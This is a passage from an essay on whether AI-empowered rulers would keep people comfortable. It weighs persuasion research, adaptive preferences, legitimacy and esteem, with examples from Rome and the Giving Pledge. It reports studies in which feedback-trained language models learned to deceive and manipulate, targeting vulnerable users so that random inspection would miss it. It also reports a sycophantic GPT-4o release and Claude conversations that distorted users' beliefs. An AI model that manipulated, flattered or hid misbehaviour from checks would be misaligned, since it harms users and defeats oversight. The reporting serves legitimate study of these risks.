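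Scoring a system by what people want at the end is more dangerous, because the system may then do anything that leaves them pleased. Carroll and colleagues compared eight scoring rules and found that each either encouraged harmful influence or was so cautious that the system often could not act. They suspect there is no simple solution, but they are fairly hopeful because people manage to help friends whose wants change without a theory of how to do it.

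A guarantee of homes, food and medicine avoids this problem, though a fixed list of goods can leave out something that matters, like the family graves in the farming valley. A guarantee of satisfaction might give secure rulers a motive for manipulation that they would otherwise lack. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs a majority for each policy and can pay to shift public opinion. Because the elite may want the opposite policy next year, it does best to keep the public almost evenly split, so that a small push is always enough. When persuasion is cheaper, the public reaches that split faster. Rulers who needed no majority would not have this reason to spend money on shifting opinion, but a promise to keep people satisfied would give them a reason, even if they didn't care whether people admired them.

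### Systems trained to please

Researchers first showed the effect in simulations. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else. An inspector who checked conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have had about a 36% chance of finding no vulnerable user.

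A milder case soon occurred in a product with real users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI's customers could leave, which gave it a reason to act quickly that AI rulers might not have.

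Users often like being flattered by AI systems. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people discussed a conflict in their lives with an AI system. Those who got a flattering version felt more certain they were in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the system more and were more likely to want to use it again.

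*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic and academic co-authors, is the largest study of real conversations. It used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 for those that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions against their values. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort beliefs. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms.

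Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have taken on false beliefs, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had written, which they then regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret its advice. The study covers only one company's product, and the classifiers sometimes make mistakes.

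In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for harm got more approval than average, as did those in which people had apparently come to believe something false. Approval was well below average when people had followed Claude into judgements or actions that went against their own values, which they often recognised and regretted. A ruler who relied on satisfaction ratings to guarantee comfort would therefore learn about the harms people had noticed but mistake the others for successes.

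Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model that scores answers during training would reward disempowering ones. They had it choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it. This kind of training doesn't seem to push systems strongly towards managing people, or to push them away from it. Nobody in these cases was trying to pacify anyone, and many of the users were looking for validation, but a ruler who wanted a docile population could train systems to produce one.

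### How far AI can change people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on deliberate persuasion, which researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute ran with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

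| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Some of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 models | About 13 |

No individual human did better than the AI average, even though the debaters included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have said in their place.

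The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

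In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. In related experiments, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between AI's effects on opinions and its effects on behaviour. A ruler might therefore persuade people to call their lives satisfying without changing how they behave.

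These effects fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared too.

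One conversation therefore falls far short of reshaping a population, but a ruler's AI could talk to everybody every day. Suppose that a conversation each month shifts someone's view by 13 points and that 60% of the accumulated shift fades before the next one. The shift would level off at about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before the next. That could easily swing an election, but it would not make most people who badly wanted a home stop wanting one. These figures also depend on the effects of repeated conversations adding up, which the experiments did not test.

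People would probably be harder to persuade about their own comfort. The AI's advantage over humans was smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, and everyone knows a good deal about being cold or hungry. They know less about what better conditions are possible, such as whether the ruler could afford homes for all. A ruler might therefore find it easier to persuade people that nothing better was available than to persuade them that single rooms were pleasant.

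### Not wanting, not knowing and not saying

States were trying to limit what people know and want long before AI existed. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave students in China a way around the government's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* reports that the participants were 1,800 university students in Beijing. Free access alone did not lead them to read politically sensitive news.

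Some students also received temporary incentives to read it, and they kept reading after the incentives ended. They became 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government.

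Before the experiment, many of these students might truthfully have said that they had no interest in foreign news. Their indifference ended once they tried it, so it was a poor guide to what they would value. The news also spread little from them to other students. Chen and Yang conclude that censorship could survive even if a large number of citizens got uncensored access. A ruler could therefore leave information freely available and still have a population that never looked at it. But these students could act on what they learned by going abroad, and people with nowhere better to go might have less reason to read foreign news.

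Other people know what they want but keep quiet. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hold a view they may not admit to. They show one group three harmless statements and ask each person only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as support for the government. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has had to say so individually.

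In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick used list experiments to measure support for the Chinese Communist Party. More than 90% of people expressed support when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% in the list experiments, which the researchers consider an upper bound. Most of the similar studies collected in Hickel's *Support for government in China* put support for or trust in national leaders or the central government between 62% and 77%. An early study by Wenfang Tang found a gap of only four percentage points between direct questions and the list experiment.

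Together, these methods could correct a ruler's satisfaction figures. Suppose 95 people in 100 say they are content, a list experiment puts the number at 70, and it falls to 45 after people spend six months learning how others live. About 25 people were hiding their discontent, and another 25 did not know what they were missing. The other 45 might include everyone in the single rooms. Their contentment is sincere, but the companions may have changed their wants too thoroughly for information to change them back.

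### Whether produced contentment is welfare

Philosophers disagree about whether these people are well off. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Wants that have shrunk or shifted to fit what is available, like the fox's, are called adaptive preferences. Elster objects that they form unconsciously to relieve frustration, unlike the wants of someone who deliberately trains himself to need less, as a Stoic might. He also distinguishes them from preferences learned through experience, which last when the options change. The fox would want the grapes again if the branch dropped.

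In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of southern India whose village had no reliable clean water. They seem to have felt no anger about these conditions until a government programme taught them that they could expect better. Nussbaum therefore judges societies by a list of things that everyone should be able to do, such as live in good health and have shelter, whatever people say they want. Her list requires only that people have these opportunities, so someone with plenty of food may still choose to fast.

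Serene Khader is less ready to conclude that such people have lost the ability to judge for themselves. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she points out that a woman who eats less than her husband may be choosing the best option she has, because she can't risk losing his support. Khader considers a preference suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and would probably be given up in better ones. She thinks outsiders should talk with the woman to find out whether her preference fits that description.

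These accounts judge the single rooms differently. Elster would object because the companions influenced people without their noticing. Keeping homes available for anyone who asked would weaken Nussbaum's objection but not Elster's. Under Khader's last condition, the ruler might escape criticism if the companions had been too effective, because people who rated the rooms at 10 and homes at 6 might not change their minds even after living in a home.

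Hedonists, who hold, like Jeremy Bentham, that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, would say that the people are well off if their contentment is real. The rooms score 92 points over ten years and the homes 90, and the rooms save the ruler 17 a year that it could spend on others. On this view, how a want arose matters only if it makes people less happy later.

The hedonist can also accuse critics of paternalism for overruling what people say about their own lives. This charge is serious because people who become disabled often grow to like their lives, and the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised the use of adaptive preference to dismiss what disabled people say about their wellbeing. A ruler who always discounted subjects' reports of satisfaction could justify forcing almost anything on them, as in cousin_it's example of conversion therapy.

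Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known reply to hedonism. He imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine, and many preferred to stay. Some of the resistance to Nozick's machine may therefore come from attachment to the life one already has, which would make it weaker evidence against hedonism.

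Even a hedonist has reason to be wary of the rooms. A rating of 10 is evidence of pleasure, but someone who has forgotten what a good life was like might give that rating while feeling no better than before. The ruler who collects the ratings also saves money if they are too high. That saving is the hedonist's main reason to prefer the rooms, and it matters less as homes become cheaper. With enough abundance, a ruler could offer everyone both a home and a companion and let them choose, at hardly any extra cost.

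### How to tell the difference

One test is whether people would endorse the way their wants arose. Asking them afterwards isn't enough, since Bob would then be glad that the system had shown him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues propose a strict standard, under which a system may influence people only if they would prefer the result to having no system, judged by both their initial wants and any they might come to have. The rooms fail because people with their present wants rate them at 2. But the standard would also stop a teacher from teaching mathematics to a pupil who hates it now and would love it later.

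A more practical test is to ask people in advance whether they accept the method. Most people agree to be changed by argument, schooling or experience without knowing where it will lead, but few would agree to a companion that hid its purpose. The public debate in Kerala passes this test, even if some women would at first have rejected its conclusion.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how fast and how far a system may shift people's preferences. The right baseline for measuring the shift depends on the setting, and may be what would have happened with little intervention or, in education, what a human tutor would have done. Limiting the rate alone would not protect people from a permanent ruler. If a system replaced 1% of people's remaining original preferences each year, only about 37% of those preferences would be left after a century. A limit on the total change would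 prevent that, but it might also block changes people would later be glad of.

Another test is whether people stay content once they know more about their situation. The ruler could choose a thousand people at random, explain how the companions work and what the rooms save him, and let them live in family homes for a year before they decide. The experiment in Beijing suggests that he would have to encourage them to try the homes, since many would ignore a leaflet. The result would also depend on who did the explaining. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, so an AI system loyal to the ruler could make the homes sound bad and report that nobody wanted one.

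The most useful test is whether people can refuse. Anyone in a single room should be able to ask for a home without losing food, medicine or company. If few people ask under those conditions, the ruler has good evidence that they like the rooms, but a lack of requests is no evidence if asking means losing meals. Drugs make this harder, because they can remove the wish to stop taking them. The ruler could require people to spend some weeks each year without the drug before choosing whether to resume it. The break would have to outlast the withdrawal symptoms, or people would go back just to end them.

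Unlike the other tests, a right to refuse helps people directly, because anyone who wants a home gets one even if everybody else is wrong about them. But the ruler has to keep enough homes available and could save money by letting them decay. The people most likely to notice would be those who still wanted to leave, and the companions would reduce their number every year.

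## Does the wish for legitimacy and esteem still bind rulers?

A ruler who lets people refuse single rooms, and keeps enough family homes for those who do, takes on an expense he could avoid. He might do so because he wants people to think well of him. People would then keep some influence, or residual leverage, even without labour, votes or force. How much they have depends on why he wants their approval.

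### Legitimacy and the cost of obedience

Rulers want legitimacy, or acceptance of their right to rule, largely because people who accept that right obey without force. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe explained that force alone serves a dictator badly because frightened people hide their opinions. The more he frightens them, the less he knows about who might join a plot. He therefore also buys loyalty by paying supporters more than they could expect from anyone else, as a firm may pay above the market wage so that its workers have something to lose.

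The political scientist Johannes Gerschewski argued in *The Three Pillars of Stability* (2013) that autocracies stay stable by using repression, winning over powerful people such as generals, and seeking legitimacy among the whole population. Some people support a regime for what it delivers, such as jobs or cheap food, and others because it represents a religion or a nation. A regime that can rely on nationalism has less need to keep people comfortable.

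AI would make legitimacy less useful to rulers. Suppose that policing a resentful population costs a ruler 50 a year and policing a contented one costs 20. Keeping people comfortable then saves 30, so it is worth doing if it costs 20. If robot police cut the two policing costs to 5 and 2, comfort saves only 3 and is no longer worth 20. Rulers spend on legitimacy to get obedience, so this spending falls along with qL, the expected loss from retaliation.

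Rulers who no longer need obedience might still have one motive for seeking legitimacy. The sociologist Max Weber observed that fortunate people want to believe they deserve their good fortune. A ruler might keep people comfortable to feel entitled to his position, but he could also feel entitled to it by deciding that they deserved no better.

### Esteem for its own sake

Many people want admiration for its own sake. The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit analysed this wish in *The Economy of Esteem* (2004). Esteem is an attitude, and people can't adopt attitudes on demand, so they can sell praise and attention but not the good opinion that praise is supposed to express.

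Esteem is unusually easy to withhold. A strike works only if thousands of workers risk their wages together, and each is tempted to leave it to the others. But hungry people stop admiring their ruler without organising or even deciding to. According to Brennan and Pettit, admiration is worth more when it comes from a larger audience or from people the admired person respects.

In the provision condition, v is the value a ruler gets from providing comfort, and it includes esteem. Suppose comfort costs 20, and a ruler values people's comfort at 5 out of kindness and the admiration it brings him at 18. The total is 23, so he provides it. Replacing workers and soldiers with machines doesn't change how much he values admiration. But if he stops caring what people think, only the 5 remains, and he no longer provides comfort.

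### Bread and circuses

Rich notables throughout the Roman Empire paid for baths, theatres, banquets and games in their home towns, and received offices, statues and inscriptions in return. The French historian Paul Veyne argued in *Bread and Circuses* (1976) that they gave largely to display their standing, not to buy off revolt. Emperors did the same on a grander scale, because magnificence was part of being an emperor. Many writers after the Roman poet Juvenal, who complained that his fellow citizens had given up politics for bread and circuses, have instead seen Roman generosity as a bribe to keep the poor quiet.

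Other historians put more weight on hunger. P. A. Brunt described the riots of the late republic in *The Roman Mob* (1966), and Peter Garnsey's *Famine and Food Supply in the Graeco-Roman World* (1988) shows how often shortages threatened ancient cities. In 57 BC, food riots led the Senate to put the general Pompey in charge of the grain supply. In AD 51 a crowd pelted the emperor Claudius with crusts of bread, and he promised to cover merchants' losses if they shipped grain in winter. Provincial notables had reason to fear crowds too, and the orator Dio of Prusa described one that set out to burn his house during a shortage.

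Rome's grain dole lasted longer than almost any welfare programme since. Gaius Gracchus introduced cheap grain for citizens in 123 BC, and it became free in 58 BC. Under Augustus, the first emperor, about 200,000 men each received some 33 kilograms of wheat a month, enough for one adult but not for a family. The dole continued in Rome for more than five centuries, with interruptions. Constantinople had its own from 332 until 618, when a Persian conquest cut off Egypt's grain.

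Fear explains some of this history. The dictator Sulla seems to have abolished the dole around 81 BC, after winning a civil war and killing his leading opponents. The consuls restored a smaller version in 73 BC, after further riots. According to the biographer Suetonius, Augustus wanted to end it for good but expected someone to bring it back to win popularity. A ruler with no possible rivals would not have that worry.

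The later empire fits Veyne's explanation better. From the late third century emperors seldom lived in Rome, so a riot there threatened them much less. Yet they kept up the rations, which by then included bread, pork and oil. Habit and the prestige of feeding the old capital probably both mattered. Veyne's explanation is still more convincing for baths and games than for grain, which he himself treated largely as state policy. That weakens the hope that esteem will secure comfort, because food is the part people can't do without.

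### The Giving Pledge

Nobody can force today's billionaires to give most of their money away, which makes them a useful test of whether the wish for esteem still influences the powerful. In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett founded the Giving Pledge, whose signers publicly promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, in their lifetimes or at death. Nobody enforces the promise, and for many signers keeping it would be almost painless. Buffett wrote in *My Philanthropic Pledge* (2010) that his family would give up nothing they needed or wanted by giving away 99%.

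Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, estimated how far signers had kept their word by dividing each signer's gifts by the sum of those gifts and the signer's remaining wealth. Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, had passed 50%. They had given away $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left. Of 22 American signers who had died, eight had given at least half, although some estates were still unsettled. The report's figures are slightly inconsistent and leave unclear whether the eight include Chuck Feeney, who gave away his entire $8 billion.

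The Institute for Policy Studies, which published the report, campaigns for higher taxes on wealth. Its method can understate the eventual giving of living signers, who may still give at death. Buffett died in December 2026 with about $158 billion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Estimates of what he had already given range from $66 billion, in the Associated Press' *Warren Buffett’s philanthropy set a new bar for the ultrawealthy* (2026), to more than $76 billion, in The Standard's *How Warren Buffett made philanthropy the billionaire endgame* (2026). By Collins and colleagues' method, he had fulfilled only about 30% of his pledge when he died, but his children are due to distribute the rest by the end of 2034.

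Fast-growing fortunes also make the promise harder to keep. The 32 original signers who are still billionaires have become 283% richer since 2010. Collins and colleagues calculate that these signers would have to give another $367 billion to reach half, which implies that they have given roughly a sixth so far. That falls far short of the promise, but it is far more than the 1% that Scott Alexander calculates would be needed after 100-fold growth. However, about 80% of the original signers' gifts went to private foundations, which may hold the money for years. The signers are also not typical, since only about 13% of American billionaires have joined.

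It is hard to tell how much the wish for esteem explains this giving. Signers' letters mostly mention gratitude to society and family, according to a study that Collins and colleagues cite, but few people would admit in public to wanting praise. Kommersant reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, traces the pledge to the financial crisis, when he says billionaires panicked that people would come for them with pitchforks. If he is right, fear was part of the motive. George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76% of his wealth by Forbes' estimate, as Fortune (2026) noted, so some people give without making a public promise.

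Fewer people signed the Giving Pledge as the praise dried up. Asharq Al-Awsat, relaying a count by CNN, reports that 96 people signed in the first two years, but only four in 2026, with less than a month of the year left. The investor Marc Andreessen says that giving a fortune away used to wash away a businessman's sins, but that people now assume he wants a tax deduction. *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the pledge's spokesperson says it has changed norms of generosity, and that Buffett called it "quite a success". But Shibu also describes two retreats. The letter of Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, disappeared from the pledge's website in 2024. In 2025 Larry Ellison, a founder of the software company Oracle, said he was amending his pledge to fund his own research institute and for-profit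 ventures.

The decline in Giving Pledge signings fits the idea that people are less willing to sign when signing earns less admiration. It is weaker evidence about giving, since signers got credit immediately and could give the money later. The economist Cowen (2026), in *Good Riddance to the ‘Giving Pledge’*, calls the pledge a vote for "image over substance".

### Whose admiration counts

Esteem protects the public only if rulers want the public's esteem. Billionaires' peers have pushed them both toward and away from the Giving Pledge. Buffett recruited signers, while the investor Peter Thiel has privately urged about a dozen to withdraw. Signers' families matter too, and Fore (2026), in *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates’ Giving Pledge*, reports that many heirs are pressing their parents to give faster.

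Esteem may keep a rich person giving without protecting any particular recipient. In June 2026 Warren Buffett broke from a "lifetime" pledge to the Gates Foundation while distancing himself from Gates (Lake 2026, *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation*). His fortune is still due to go to charity, but patients who relied on the foundation had no part in the quarrel.

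AI rulers would have very few peers, and those peers might be more impressed by a fleet of starships than by well-fed subjects. Subjects' admiration would also mean little to a ruler who did not respect them. The philosopher Hegel thought that a master gets little satisfaction from a slave's recognition because he does not regard the slave as an equal. People who had depended on a ruler for generations, and knew far less than his machines, might struggle to earn that respect.

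Some rulers care more about posterity. Augustus left an account of his achievements to stand in front of his tomb, and it lists his gifts to the Roman people alongside his conquests. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander suggests that future historians will study today's generation closely, and points out that Christians still honour St Veronica for handing Jesus a cloth. A ruler who expected such attention might want to be remembered as kind. But this can restrain him only if he doesn't control what later generations read, and a ruler who lived indefinitely could keep changing the record.

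### Admiration that costs less than comfort

Herd thinks enforced adulation would lose much of its appeal for a secure ruler. He says most people would rather spend eternity as a great hero than as a great villain if both were equally easy, and that the simplest way to be admired is to give people what they want. He accepts that a ruler could have an AI make everyone think highly of him, but considers this a poor match for the ordinary wish for approval.

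Rulers have often settled for less than sincere esteem. The emperor Nero, who fancied himself a singer, recruited more than 5,000 young men to applaud him, according to Suetonius, and nobody could leave the theatre while he sang. Herd could answer that most dictators demand applause for practical reasons. *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), by the political scientist Lisa Wedeen, argues that Syrians under Hafez al-Assad acted as if they revered him, and that the regime used this pretence to enforce obedience whether or not anyone believed it. A secure ruler would have no practical use for such a display. But Nero's applause gained him little politically and offended many senators, so he seems to have simply enjoyed it.

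Persuasive AI systems might also make people sincerely admire a ruler, so he would not have to choose between earning admiration and forcing applause. Suppose he values earned admiration at 30 and AI-produced admiration at 15.

| How he gets admiration | Value to him | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping people comfortable | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Having machines persuade them | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Keeping people comfortable, after abundance lowers the cost | 30 | 2 | 28 |

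The ruler chooses persuasion at first, although he likes earned admiration twice as much. He switches to earning admiration once comfort costs less than 16. Abundance therefore helps here as well, but only if he can tell the two kinds of admiration apart and cares about the difference. A flattering AI might tell him that he had earned all of it.

### Monuments and unpopular people

Even sincere admiration can reward the wrong things. Roman notables put much of their money into buildings and games, which carried the giver's name and drew a crowd. Brennan and Pettit point out that esteem depends partly on how an act compares with what people expect. A ruler who provides the same food every year soon gets little credit for it, while each new monument attracts attention.

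Suppose that starting to provide comfort wins a ruler admiration worth 30 to him in the first year, and that its value falls by a fifth each year as people get used to the comfort. By the third year the admiration is worth 19, less than the 20 that comfort costs him each year. He might still continue because people would despise him for stopping. If avoiding their contempt is worth 25 to him, he continues. Steady provision therefore depends more on his dislike of being despised than on his love of praise, and it also depends on people daring to tell him that they despise him.

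Unpopular minorities are harder to protect. The Roman dole went to citizens whether or not they were poor, and excluded slaves and foreigners. During a severe famine, Augustus expelled most foreigners from the city, except doctors and teachers, to save food. Suppose a ruler cares only about his popularity, and the majority dislikes a small minority so much that he would lose admiration by providing for them. He will leave them out. Abundance wouldn't change his mind, because he would lose that admiration even if their comfort cost nothing.

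A society can change what it admires, however. Historian Peter Brown's *Poverty and Leadership in the Later Roman Empire* (2002) describes how Christian bishops presented themselves as lovers of the poor, whom earlier civic donors had not singled out. Caring for beggars and strangers became a way to earn public honour. Admiration can also shift away from charity. Andrew Carnegie thought it a disgrace to die rich, but in May 2026 Jeff Bezos said that his companies would do society much more good than his charity, and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to Semafor's *How will the tech barons be remembered?*. A ruler who shared Bezos's view could seek admiration for his factories instead of for charity.

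### How much leverage this leaves

The wish for esteem protects everyone only if the ruler wants esteem from his subjects, can't satisfy that wish with fewer resources, would be ashamed to stop providing, and isn't admired for leaving somebody out. If each condition had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all four would be true about 41% of the time. A ruler who didn't meet one condition might still provide out of kindness, and one who met all four would need only a mild wish for approval, since keeping everyone comfortable could take a tiny share of his wealth. Esteem therefore makes provision noticeably more likely under human rulers. AI systems that ruled for themselves might not want esteem at all, and if they picked up a taste for approval in training, they might satisfy it by flattering people.

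People have little control over how strong this leverage is, because they can withhold their admiration but can't make a ruler want it. Voters can remove a politician even if he doesn't care what they think of him. The wish for esteem may also lead the powerful to give away money while keeping their power. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which could be worth nearly $80 billion, but the company's filing to sell shares to the public describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Under the planned rules, a founder could give away 98% of those shares and still help to decide how a controlling block votes, although a separate trust could appoint most of the board. The founders may well keep their word, and admiration would be one reason to, but people may admire a generous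 ruler without asking him to give up the power to change his mind.
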